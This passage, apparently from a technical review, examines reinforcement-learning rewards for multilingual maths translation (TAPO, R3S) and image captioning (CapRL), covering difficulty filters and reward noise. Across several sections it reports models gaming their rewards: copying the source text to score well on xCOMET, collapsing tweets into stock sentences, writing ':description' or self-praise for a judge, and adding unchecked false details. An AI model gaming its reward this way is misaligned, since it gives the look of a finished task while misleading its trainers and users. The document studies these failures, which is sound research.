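| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

The frequency of mixed groups explains much of this. When Qwen3-4B trained on the easiest questions, only 3.7% of steps had a mixed group, versus 34.1% on the hardest. Llama started out weaker at these problems, so even its easiest questions gave mixed groups 20.9% of the time, and the choice of subset mattered much less.

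"Hardest" here means the hardest grade-school problems, many of which these models sometimes solved. The experiment is therefore better evidence for removing very easy questions than for keeping nearly impossible ones. Training on the hardest tenth also beat training on a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points. Pikus and colleagues report that only training on hard questions improved results on AIME 2025, but the improvement was one problem out of 15.

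The lower limit on pass rate may matter most for excluding questions the model never solves. In the experiments of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, adding harder questions almost always helped as long as the base model occasionally solved them, though this also made the training set larger. Training on questions the base model had never solved gave unstable results.

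Easier questions can be better for training when their answers are simpler to check. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) compared small models trained on GSM8K with models trained on the harder MATH collection, and tested both on MATH problems with numerical answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, the GSM8K model scored 44.6% and the MATH models about 39%. At 0.5 billion, the MATH models did better. The paper attributes the GSM8K model's advantage at the larger size to the cleaner signal from GSM8K's plain numerical answers. But the two collections also differ in wording and subject, so difficulty is only one possible cause.

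Training on harder maths questions can also reduce performance on easier tasks in other domains. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either unfiltered maths questions or a filtered set of mostly harder ones. The model trained on the filtered set scored higher on AIME 2024 (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks (73.1% versus 82.3%).

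### The number and variety of questions

In a second experiment, Pikus and colleagues separated the effect of question difficulty from that of the number of questions. They divided 1,000 GSM8K questions into those with a pass rate below 25% and the rest. For Phi-4, this gave 343 hard questions and 657 easier ones. Test accuracy was 92% after training on the hard questions, 80% after training on all the easier ones, and 78% after training on 343 of the easier ones. Roughly halving the number of easier questions therefore lowered accuracy by 2 points, while using hard questions instead of the same number of easier ones raised it by 14. Results were similar for two Qwen models.

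Pikus and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with one question per step, so a smaller set meant more repetition but the same amount of training. In TRIT, fewer questions mean less training, so their result doesn't show that TRIT could lose half its questions with as little harm.

The size of the original pool also matters. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) reports that filters for format, duplication and difficulty together removed 94% of the candidate maths problems but still left 62,000. TRIT began with 3,000 per language.

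Chakma and colleagues compared two difficulty filters, one that removed 5.0% of the groups that could have changed the model and another that removed 27.6%. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model five times with each filter, and also ran controls that removed the same number of questions at random. Final accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to rule out differences of that size, but it suggests that a filter can discard a good deal of usable training data without greatly reducing accuracy.

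Variety seems to matter mainly for performance on unfamiliar tasks. *Forge* (2026) trained on either three or ten types of optimisation problem, using 3.3 times less data per type with ten so that the total was about equal. The average score on other kinds of task was 53.0 with three types and 53.6 with ten, a very small difference.

*SPARQ* (2025) found a larger effect with a fixed number of synthetic maths problems. Choosing problems for diversity instead of at random raised accuracy on unfamiliar problems from 19% to 25%, and choosing for quality helped on familiar ones. The study trained models to imitate solutions, so its results may not carry over to GRPO.

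According to *CircuitLens* (2026), one reason results on selection vary is that no filter can choose a varied set of questions when the available ones are all alike. Its selection method beat random choice by up to 2.9% on DAPO's diverse collection, but had no detectable effect on a narrow collection of olympiad problems.

At the other extreme, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training on one or two maths problems can work as well as training on thousands. One of these was a simple algebra problem that the model could almost solve already, and its reference answer, 12.8, was slightly less accurate than 12.7. The training probably brought out reasoning skills that the model already had. A translator is unlikely to benefit in the same way, because it can't practise a term, such as the Korean word for "trapezium", on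 problems that don't contain it.

### Narrowing what the model can solve

A model can become more accurate on average while losing the ability to solve some problems. Researchers detect this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH dataset for 512 steps and measured pass@128. They ranked questions by the model's accuracy after a preliminary training run and removed those it never solved.

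| Training questions | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on easy questions reduced pass@128 on all three benchmarks. Training on hard questions roughly preserved it, and the 0.2-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to one problem. With a Llama model, training on only the hard questions lowered the OlympiadBench score from 61.0% to 57.8%, while training on all questions lowered it to 50.4%. Nguyen and colleagues don't give the sizes of the subsets, so the number of training questions may account for some of the difference.

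Between 512 and 2,048 steps of training on hard questions, the Qwen model became better at problems that the original model had never solved but worse at easier ones, and its overall pass@128 fell.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how narrowing could spread between questions. During reinforcement learning, the model eventually solved fewer training questions than the base model did through repeated sampling. It also tried fewer different answers to questions it had not yet solved, apparently because it had become more certain about other questions.

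These results are another reason to doubt TRIT's strict thresholds. If the filter also restricts which questions are used for reasoning training, as in TRIT's printed algorithm, a high θ shifts that training towards easy questions, like those that reduced pass@128 here.

### Why a solvability filter keeps easy questions

Ordinary filters "typically retain questions within an intermediate pass-rate range", according to *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training on less data. A model learns nothing from a question it always solves. Such a question is ideal for training a translator, however, because a failure on the translated version suggests that the translation is at fault.

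Choosing questions by reward variance would therefore be a mistake in translation training. Suppose again that four in five translations are faithful, that the solver always fails on damaged ones, and that a translation earns a reward if the solver succeeds in any of six independent attempts. The variance of the translation reward then comes partly from differences in translation quality and partly from chance in whether the solver succeeds on faithful translations.

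| Solver's success rate on faithful translations | Variance of translation reward | Share of variance due to luck |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.17 | 7% |
| 100% | 0.16 | 0% |

The variance is highest when the solver succeeds only 15% of the time, but three-quarters of that variance is noise. Dynamic sampling would have a similar problem with groups of translations. It would discard easy questions whose translations were all good and replace them with other groups, including some that had mixed results only by luck.

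Ordinary training sometimes removes hard questions because it is unclear whether the model or the question is at fault when the model fails. The cross-domain study rejected questions that a strong 30-billion-parameter model failed in all 16 attempts, since these often had wrong reference answers or unclear wording. It also rejected questions on which a weaker model did better than the strong one, and attributed these cases to wrong answers that the weaker model had probably memorised. Like a solvability filter, these rules use a solver's failures to identify questions with unreliable rewards.

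### Alternatives to a fixed selection

A question's pass rate depends on the model and on how long its answers are allowed to be. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), letting a 120-billion-parameter model write up to 64,000 tokens instead of 16,000 cut the share of hard questions from 33.1% to 10.6%. TRIT's limit is 8,192 tokens, so some questions its filter rejects may only need longer solutions.

Small samples also make pass rates uncertain. Chakma and colleagues called a question hard if its pass rate was at most 0.1. They estimate that two tests of the same model, with eight attempts per question, would agree on only 63% of the questions that either test marked as hard. Reaching 80% agreement would take about 40 attempts per question. They had also set aside 218 questions because at least one training run never solved them, but the model later solved 116 of these at least once in 128 attempts.

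Re-testing questions during training accounts for changes in the model, and there is fairly good evidence that it helps. Bae and colleagues kept questions with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. Their model scored 29.8% when they re-tested questions at every step, 26.3% when they selected questions once using the starting model's pass rates, and 28.4% when they used a stronger model's pass rates instead. TRIT and R3S already re-test their questions.

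*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) instead generates new questions as the model improves. One of its programs creates lists of numbers to sort, and makes the lists longer once the model gets 90% of the longest ones right. Adjusting the difficulty this way produced more mixed groups than fixed ranges of difficulty did. It also led to higher accuracy, including on 50 kinds of problem not used in training. The fixed ranges either became too easy or contained too many unsuitable questions.

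Weighting keeps all the questions but changes how much each one counts. GRPO already does this to some extent by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In Chakma and colleagues' runs, this made the average scaling factor about 17% larger for hard questions than for easy ones, among groups with both correct and incorrect answers. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) further amplifies the advantages of hard questions within dynamic sampling. *DARE* (2026) adjusts both question selection and the training signal to difficulty, and reports that the combination improves accuracy and efficiency. In translation training, amplifying hard questions would also amplify the reward noise caused by the solver's chance successes and failures.

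Like R3S, other methods use hints to make unsolved questions usable. *GHPO* (2025) adds the first half of a reference solution to a question that the model keeps failing. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) controls the difficulty by varying the length of this opening, since a longer one usually raises the pass rate. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints and uses them only when every attempt has failed.

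The clearest evidence for hints comes from a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026). Plain GRPO reached 99.1% on easy problems but stayed at 0.0% on hard ones. Training with hints reached 99.5% on the hard problems when tested without hints. On average, only 7.4 hinted answers per run were good enough to use. These few answers had such a large effect because the same difficult steps recurred in many problems, which happens less in real mathematics. The simulation also showed that more help is not always better.

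Making more attempts at each question is the simplest alternative, but it works only if the model has some chance of success. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 8 attempts has a 15% chance of including both successes and failures, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models used in TRIT, failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems.

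For a translator, giving the solver more attempts would reduce wrong penalties but increase wrong rewards. If the solver succeeds one time in six on a faithful translation, increasing the attempts from 6 to 24 cuts the chance of a wrong penalty from 33% to about 1%. But if the solver guesses the intended answer from a damaged translation 5% of the time, the chance of a wrong reward rises from 26% to 71%.

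## TAPO: what a reward for correct answers alone leaves untaught

Dropping hard questions reduces undeserved penalties, but a bad translation can still earn a reward if the solver reaches the right answer. Huang and colleagues released TAPO (Translation-Augmented Policy Optimization) in March 2026, and their experiments give some idea of how much this matters. They trained the same models with a reward for correct answers alone and with an added reward for translation quality, then had another model grade the translations.

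The questions are grade-school problems, and the models solve most of them in English. So if the models' translations don't improve, hard questions are unlikely to be the main reason.

### Translating and solving in one response

TAPO trains a model to answer non-English maths questions by reasoning in English. In a single response, the model writes an English translation of the question between two tags, then solves the problem. It writes eight responses to each question, and each response receives two rewards. The answer reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The translation reward is the translation's score on an automatic metric such as ChrF++. Both rewards are 0 if the tags are missing.

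Huang and colleagues compute a separate GRPO advantage from each reward. The solution gets the answer advantage, and the translation gets a mixture of the two:

A*_trans = α · A_trans + (1 − α) · A_answer

At α = 0, the whole response gets the answer advantage, as in ordinary GRPO with a reward for correct answers. At α = 1, only the metric's score counts for the translation. The main experiments use α = 0.25.

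Suppose a model writes four responses to the earlier robe problem. Two translate it faithfully and score 0.8 on the metric. The other two repeat the earlier mistake, mistranslating bolts of fibre as cages, and score 0.4. In each pair, one response reaches the right answer.

| Translation | Answer | A_trans | A_answer | Mixture at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Right | +1 | +1 | +1 |
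| Faithful | Wrong | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Cages | Right | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Cages | Wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With the answer reward alone, the faithful translations and the cage translations would both have an average advantage of zero, so training on this group would favour neither. With the mixture, the averages are +0.25 for the faithful translations and −0.25 for the cage translations. But the faithful translation with a wrong answer still gets a negative advantage, and the cage translation with a right answer still gets a positive one. Those signs would reverse only if α were above 0.5.

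The metric matters most when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because the answer advantage is then zero and only α · A_trans remains. Training on a question that the model always solves can therefore still improve its translations, whereas a reward for answers alone would have no effect.

### Training on answers alone

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on five languages each, with about 7,400 questions per language. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the models' English translations of MGSM problems from ten languages. The accuracy figures also include the English problems.

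| Training | Qwen: translation score | Qwen: MGSM accuracy | Llama: translation score | Llama: MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 63.0% | 66.0 | 49.7% |
| Answer reward only | 70.1 | 76.4% | 72.0 | 75.1% |
| Answer and ChrF++ rewards | 74.6 | 77.1% | 78.8 | 76.4% |

The 63.0% is the untrained Qwen's average score across the eleven languages. The original table lists 44.8%, which is the model's average across the five training languages.

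For both models, the answer reward alone produced about 95% of the total gain in accuracy, but only 37% of Qwen's gain in translation quality and 47% of Llama's. A model can therefore achieve nearly all of the accuracy gain while its translations remain clearly worse than they could be.

Most of Qwen's gain from answer rewards came from Swahili, where its translation score rose from 7.7 to 19.9, and Telugu, where it rose from 17.8 to 33.7. Bengali and Thai improved less, and none of the other six languages improved. Japanese fell from 81.1 to 79.9 even though it was one of the training languages. Once a translation is good enough to solve the problem, its remaining faults seldom change the answer, so the answer reward does little to correct them.

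Adding the ChrF++ reward improved Qwen's translations from all ten languages compared with training on answers alone. But the 0.7-point gain in average accuracy came entirely from Swahili, where accuracy rose from 40.9% to 49.0%. Accuracy in the other ten languages fell by 0.1 points on average. For example, the German translation score rose from 82.7 to 87.5, but accuracy on German problems rose only from 84.6% to 85.0%.

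Better translation may help more on unfamiliar questions. On MSVAMP, another set of simple word problems, training on answers alone lowered Qwen's accuracy from 77.6% to 76.4%, while adding the translation reward raised it to 80.2%. Better translation explains only part of that gain, because the model trained with both rewards also beat the answer-only model by 2.7 points on the English questions, which need no translation.

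Huang and colleagues take the small improvement under answer rewards as a sign that task success is a weak training signal for translation. But practice in understanding Swahili and Telugu questions may account for most of Qwen's improvement. They also trained a version of Qwen to solve the questions directly in English without writing a translation first, and it scored 69.9 on translation afterwards, almost the same as the 70.1 of the version that wrote translations during training.

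The Llama results support the original interpretation better. Llama's translation score fell from 66.0 to 59.3 when training had no translation step, but rose to 72.0 when the rewarded response included a translation.

### Right answers from wrong translations

The Qwen model that misread the robe problem was trained only on Swahili questions and rewarded only for correct answers. Its accuracy on Swahili MGSM problems rose from 12.95% to 38.95%, but it often got the right number despite misreading the story.

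The Swahili text gives the number of bolts as the digit 2, which a model can copy without knowing any Swahili. It then needs to understand only "half" and "total" to reach the answer, 3. The response earns the full reward, and GRPO reinforces the misreading along with the arithmetic. A solvability filter can't prevent this false positive, because the problem is easy in English.

Huang and colleagues don't report how common such cases were, but their scores imply a minimum. On Gemini's scale, 66 means a good translation with only minor issues. The answer-only Qwen model averaged 19.9 in Swahili, so at most 30% of its translations could have scored 66 or higher, yet it solved 40.9% of the Swahili problems. So if Gemini's Swahili grades are reliable, at least a quarter of the model's correct answers came with translations that scored below 66.

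TAPO makes this kind of error more likely than R3S does, because the model can still see the original question while solving the problem. If its translation leaves out a condition, the model can find that condition in the Swahili text. In R3S the solver reads only the translation, and Liu and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 5.3% without a filter and 2.2% with one. TAPO's answer-only results are therefore a poor guide to how well R3S's reward works, though they do show the danger of giving the solver a way to reach the answer without relying on the translation.

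### Copying the source text

Rewarding translations with a metric can fail too. When Huang and colleagues used xCOMET as the translation reward, Qwen learned to copy the source text between the translation tags, because xCOMET often gives such copies high scores. Gemini's score for the Swahili translations fell from 7.7 to 0.00. The German score fell from 84.1 to 51.5, even though German wasn't one of Qwen's training languages.

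Accuracy hardly changed when the xCOMET model stopped translating. It solved 76.2% of MGSM problems, compared with 76.4% for the answer-only model. In Swahili, it solved 45.3%, compared with 40.9% for the answer-only model, despite a translation score of zero. Three-quarters of the weight in the translation's advantage was on the answer, but that didn't discourage copying, because the model could solve the problem from the original text.

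This failure depended on both the metric and the model. Llama didn't learn to copy when trained with xCOMET, and its translation score reached 77.8. Qwen reached 73.9 with COMETKiwi, a metric that needs no reference translation.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu and colleagues show another way to exploit these metrics. MetricX gave a Chinese translation −2.05, close to the maximum of 0, even though it contained an invented clause about athletes being able to train without worrying about safety. To catch such additions, the researchers matched the words of each translation with those of the source and lowered the reward for unmatched words in either text.

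But that check also rewarded translations that mix languages, because words copied from the source match perfectly. TAPO therefore used a program to detect and mask passages in the wrong language before matching the words. A translation that fails the final language check gets the minimum reward of −25.

Combining metrics can also help. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, found that rewarding only COMET or COMETKiwi caused a rapid fall in BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The model had begun to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. Adding BLEU to COMET in the reward made both scores rise.

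BLEU can fall without the model exploiting the reward, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate between English and Chinese with three different rewards. The scores are for English to Chinese.

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
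| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| BLEU plus COMETKiwi | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the low BLEU score under the COMETKiwi reward to freer wording that keeps the meaning. The rise in xCOMET, which none of the rewards included, partly supports this explanation. But xCOMET and COMETKiwi are both neural metrics and may overrate the same mistakes. The combined reward is the safer choice because it kept most of the gain in xCOMET and had the highest BLEU score.

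### Adding the rewards or keeping them apart

Combining a translation reward with an answer reward is more complicated than combining two translation metrics, because the translation and the solution can differ in quality. Huang and colleagues tried applying the sum of the translation and answer rewards to the whole response. About 30% of the resulting advantages were positive for a wrong answer or negative for a right one.

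This is bound to happen when all eight answers are correct. The totals then differ only because of the translation scores, so a response with a below-average translation gets a negative advantage on its entire solution, including correct arithmetic. If all eight answers are wrong, faulty reasoning gets a positive advantage whenever it follows an above-average translation.

The 30% figure overstates the harm to translation training. When a faithful translation is followed by a wrong answer but receives a positive advantage, the figure counts this as an error, even though the positive advantage is correct for the translation itself.

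Summing the rewards gave an MGSM accuracy of 75.5% for Qwen and 74.1% for Llama, compared with 77.1% and 76.4% with separate advantages. The accuracies with summed rewards are also about a point below the answer-only results. The translation reward therefore seems to help accuracy only if it doesn't interfere with training the solution, although differences of about a point could be due to chance.

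Huang and colleagues also varied α. Accuracy was highest at 0.25 and lowest at 0.75 for both models. Translation quality rose steeply between 0 and 0.25 and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that a large translation signal outweighs the logical constraints needed to solve the problem.

But α affects only the translation's advantage. The solution gets the full answer advantage whatever α is. If the fall in accuracy is real, the translations may have become less useful for solving the problems, even though Gemini rated them about as highly. The translation updates may instead have damaged the model's reasoning, since the same weights produce both the translation and the solution.

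### Useful translations and faithful ones

*English is not all you need* (Huo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents RBT (Rewarding Better Translation), which trains a separate translator to help a fixed model perform a task. The training uses task accuracy and other signals. The translator learns when to keep words in the original language or introduce words from other languages, and Huo and colleagues report consistent improvements on a wide range of multilingual datasets.

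A partly translated question can be more faithful than a fully English one. If a question is about a local dish with no English name, keeping the original word preserves information that a rough English equivalent would lose, though an English reader may find the text hard to follow. "Better" in RBT means more useful to the model, not necessarily more readable or more faithful.

A much older experiment shows how far a translation's usefulness can diverge from its faithfulness. Tebbifakhr, Bentivogli and colleagues (*Machine Translation for Machines*, 2019) trained models to translate German and Italian tweets into English for a classifier that labelled them positive or negative. The reward was the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.

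The classification F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 83.2 to 84.4 for German and from 81.6 to 84.5 for Italian. The classifier scored 85.1 on the English versions of the tweets. But the translators had learned to replace positive tweets with sentences such as "It's good!" or "I'm happy" and negative ones with "I'm sorry", so their BLEU scores fell close to zero.

These outputs satisfy the definition in *Learning to Detect Unacceptable Machine Translations for Downstream Tasks* (2020), which calls a translation acceptable for a task if it correctly transfers the information the task requires. Sentiment classification only requires choosing between two labels, so a translation can lose almost everything in the tweet except its sentiment. Solving a maths problem requires its quantities and the relations between them, so a translator can't reduce every problem to the same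 few sentences, but it can still mistranslate "bolts" as "cages".

The sentiment translators were also classifying the tweets, since they had to determine whether a tweet was positive before writing "It's good!". The equivalent in maths is writing the answer into the translated question, which is harder because the translator must first solve the problem.

How hard a system optimises the reward also matters. When Tebbifakhr and colleagues used a standard method that sampled one translation at a time, F1 rose by only 0.5 points for German and 0.8 for Italian, but BLEU also rose, by 0.8 and 1.4 points. The stereotyped sentences appeared when they sampled five translations and trained on the one with the highest reward. So even if task success and translation quality both improve modestly, they may not keep improving together under stronger optimisation.

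LUAR, the system in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), avoids this risk by using task success only to train the decision to translate. The model can answer a question directly or call a translator first. Its reward prioritizes a correct answer and encourages a call only when a translation is likely to help. During training, the translator always returns the reference English version, so the model can't increase its reward by changing the translation.

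## CapRL: image captions rewarded by a reader's answers

An image caption can be tested with several questions, whereas the translation of a maths problem can be tested with only one. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained a vision model to write captions by having a language model answer multiple-choice questions from them. This solver, called the reader, can't see the image, so if it is asked what colour a frisbee is, it can answer from a caption that mentions a red frisbee but has to guess if the caption leaves the frisbee out.

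The captioner is Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the reader is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The captioner writes a group of captions for each image without being given the questions. For each caption, the system draws several questions at random from those written for that image and shuffles the answer options every time. The caption's reward is the share of questions the reader answers correctly, and GRPO compares the captions in the group. Without the questions, the captioner has to describe whatever might come up rather than just write down the answer, as the sentiment translators did.

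### The with-and-without-image filter

A much larger vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote five questions for each image. Xing and colleagues then kept the set

Q = {(q, a) ∈ D : M(q, I) = a and M(q) ≠ a}

where D is the full collection of questions q and answers a, I is the image and M is the filtering model, another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A question stays only if M answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. In practice, M answered each question four times under each condition, with the options shuffled, and the filter required high accuracy with the image and low accuracy without it. About 75,000 images and their questions remained.

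The requirement to answer correctly with the image is a solvability filter. It removes questions that are ambiguous, have wrong reference answers, or ask about print too small for a 3-billion-parameter model to read. The captioner started out as the same model, so the details it can't make out when asked directly are also the ones it is most likely to get wrong in a caption. Once the filter has removed the questions about those details, a false description of them doesn't lower the captioner's reward.

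Keeping only questions that are answered wrongly without the image removes those that the reader could answer without the caption. Some of these give the answer away in their wording, and others need only general knowledge. The filter would probably remove "What colour is the banana?" if the banana is yellow and keep it if the banana is green. The remaining questions are therefore more often about unusual facts, and the captioner receives less reward for stating ordinary ones.

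This half of the filter also discards some good questions because of lucky guesses. With four options and one blind answer per question, it would discard a quarter of the questions that need the image. If it sampled four blind answers and allowed up to two to be correct, it would discard only 5%.

TRIT and R3S have no such test, so problems the solver has memorised pass their filters. A comparable test for maths would delete a condition from the English problem and drop the problem if the solver still reached the reference answer.

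Xing and colleagues compared training on 20,000 examples that passed the filter with training on 20,000 whose questions leaked their answers. The leaky set gave an average score 1.1 points lower across five benchmarks. On InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, the captioner scored 40.2% without this training, 58.9% after training on leaky questions, and 60.2% after training on filtered ones, so the leaky questions still produced more than nine-tenths of the gain.

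One reason is that the filter was strict enough to reject some questions that leaked very little. GRPO also limits the damage, because a question that the reader always answers correctly gives every caption in the group the same credit. Xing and colleagues did not separately test the other half of the filter, which removes unsolvable questions.

### Why one lucky answer can't be enough

The R3S rule of rewarding any success in six attempts suits integer answers but wouldn't suit multiple-choice questions. A reader guessing at random among four options would have an 82% chance (1 − 0.75⁶) of getting at least one of six attempts right.

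| Reader's accuracy on each attempt | At least one of six correct | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 82% | 25% |
| 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 90% |

Under the R3S rule, an excellent caption would score only 18 percentage points higher than an empty one. Averaging widens the gap to 65 points. Guessing still adds the same 25% to the expected score of every useless caption, so GRPO doesn't favour one of them over another.

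Averaging also reduces the noise. The reward for an empty caption has a standard deviation of 0.43 if the reader answers once and about 0.15 if it answers eight times independently. Shuffling the options is useful because language models tend to pick options in certain positions. A reader that always picks option C would be right every time on a question whose correct answer is C, but only one time in four on average if the options are shuffled.

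Xing and colleagues varied the number of answers per caption. The average score was 47.3% with one answer, 47.6% with two, 48.4% with four and 48.3% with eight. They attribute the lower score with one answer to the reader's position preferences, though ordinary sampling noise would have the same effect.

The reader's instructions discourage guessing too. Their worked examples include a fifth option, that the caption doesn't contain the answer, which would bring the blind success rate below 25% if the reader used it. In one example, the caption mentions a child waving a British flag, the question asks for the flag's colour, and the correct response is the fifth option. A captioner rewarded by such a reader can earn more reward by spelling out things any person would know. One of the trained model's sample captions, of a couple on a garden bench, gives the colours of the Union Jack twice.

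### Results

The main evaluation, called Prism, resembles the training reward. Each model captions the images in eleven benchmarks, and a language model answers the benchmark questions from the captions alone.

| Captioner | Average of 11 benchmarks | InfoVQA | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 39.9% | 40.2% | 65.6% |
| Trained on scores from UnifiedReward | 38.4% | 33.6% | 54.9% |
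| Trained on scores from Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| CapRL | 48.3% | 64.8% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 48.3% | 60.8% | 80.2% |

Training on a judge's scores failed in opposite ways with two different judges. UnifiedReward, a general reward model, gave higher scores to short captions, and the captioner trained on it eventually wrote nothing but ":description". The captioner scored by Qwen2.5-VL-3B learned to write long passages praising its own description. Question answering avoids both failures because neither kind of output helps the reader answer questions about the image.

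The evaluation used a fine-tuned version of the training reader, so part of the gain could come from captions that suit this model. Xing and colleagues did not vary the training reader in their ablations. A weak reader might miss a fact in a long caption and wrongly lower the caption's reward, while a strong one might infer facts that the caption never states.

A second experiment depends less on the reader. Xing and colleagues used the captions to train new vision models, which then answered questions with access to the images. Training on captions from the existing DenseFusion collection gave an average score of 57.1% over twelve benchmarks, and training on CapRL captions of the same images gave 59.9%. The captions therefore contain information that other models can learn from, though this result doesn't show that every statement in them is true.

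One question per image worked almost as well as two or three. With 20,000 images, the average score rose from 40.6% before training to 48.0% with one question each, and to 48.5% with two or three. The captioner can't predict which detail the question will concern, so it has to learn to cover many. Sparse questions are therefore enough for coverage, but they are much less useful for accuracy, because the reader uses only the part of the caption relevant to the question.

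### More complete, but not clearly more accurate

Xing and colleagues present several sample captions as comprehensive and accurate, including one of an infographic about American Olympians in 2012. This caption says that the goalkeeper Hope Solo won a bronze medal in soccer, but her team won gold. The infographic ranks athletes by their influence on social media, and the captioner apparently mistook Solo's third place in that ranking for an Olympic result. The caption would still earn full reward on a question about her influence score.

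Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CCCaption* that such errors can grow during training. The captions became markedly less correct in the later stages, even as the reward for answering questions kept rising. They attribute this to false details that no question covers. Longer captions are more likely to contain an answer, and the reward doesn't penalize the rest of their content.

The finished CapRL model looks less bad than that curve suggests. When Tang and colleagues split captions into single claims and checked them against the images, CapRL's captions averaged 66.91% correct, compared with 67.77% for the model it was trained from. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reports that on another test factuality rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5, while coverage rose far more, from 59.3 to 73.7. The share of true statements seems to have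 stayed about the same while the captions became much more complete.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) tested the released CapRL model in *BalCapRL* and found that its captions were about three times as long as the original model's. If the number of claims grew in proportion, the number of false claims grew too, on either measure of accuracy. The real increase is probably smaller because of repetition, but someone reading the whole caption would still find more errors than before.

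The loss of precision is clearer in video captions. For objects in the CaReBench benchmark, the method Yang and colleagues used raised recall from 29.9% to 54.8% but lowered precision from 80.3% to 70.6%. They note that some of the extra details were valid but missing from the reference descriptions, and acknowledge that longer captions also sometimes include invented details.

It is unclear whether people would prefer the longer captions. Ye and colleagues found that CapRL raised accuracy on CaptionQA, a question-answering test, from 70.0% to 82.6%, but lowered the score on CapArena, where a model compares pairs of captions, from −34.0 to −50.6. When Tang and colleagues ran CapArena with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, the score rose from −6.9 to 17.6. The two CapArena results can't both be a reliable guide to caption quality, and a judge's bias toward long or short text could explain the difference.

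Yang and colleagues limited caption length directly by adding a reward that stays at its maximum up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. Without a limit, captions kept growing until more than 30% of them were cut off. The limit removes some redundancy, but a false statement in a 1,000-token caption still doesn't lower the reward unless a question happens to involve it.

### Checking the caption's own statements

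Writing more questions about the image can't solve this, since a caption can include an invented object that no question writer would think to ask about. Tang and colleagues instead added questions taken from the caption. Their system splits the caption into short claims, a vision model scores each claim from 0 to 1 against the image, and the average score is a correctness reward. A separate completeness reward is the share of questions about the image that the caption answers. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward alone and with both.

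| Reward | ChartQA: questions answered | ChartQA: correctness | OCRBench: questions answered | OCRBench: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 64.5% | 50.2% | 82.3% |
| Completeness only | 74.6% | 65.8% | 47.9% | 81.9% |
| Correctness only | 71.6% | 68.1% | 40.5% | 83.6% |
| Both | 75.1% | 66.7% | 55.3% | 83.1% |

On OCRBench, which tests the reading of text in images, rewarding correctness alone lowered the score for questions answered by almost ten points. A model rewarded this way can avoid false claims by making fewer claims. Ye and colleagues had the same problem with a reward that included precision. Without a minimum length, their captions became shorter than the untrained model's.

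The combined reward improved all four scores, but correctness over nine benchmarks rose only from 70.19% to 70.57%. The checker may be part of the reason. It was Qwen3-VL-2B, like the captioner, so it may well make the same mistakes, such as taking a glass for a plastic cup, and approve the false claim. The system also checked at most five claims per caption, which left much of a long caption unchecked.

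Ye and colleagues combined three rewards: the share of claims that are true and refer to something visible, coverage of a reference caption, and the quality of the language. Their model scored 75.0% on CaptionQA, well below CapRL's 82.6%, but did much better than CapRL on CapArena, scoring −3.8. When they removed the language reward, the captions grew long again and the CapArena score fell to −51.0, close to CapRL's. *VCap* (2026) also treats correctness and completeness as independent, taking candidate facts from a reference caption and checking them against the image. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found that scoring only the errors in the model's own caption steadily reduced invented details without greatly increasing omissions, while comparing the caption with a reference favoured coverage.

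### Letting the reader ask for more

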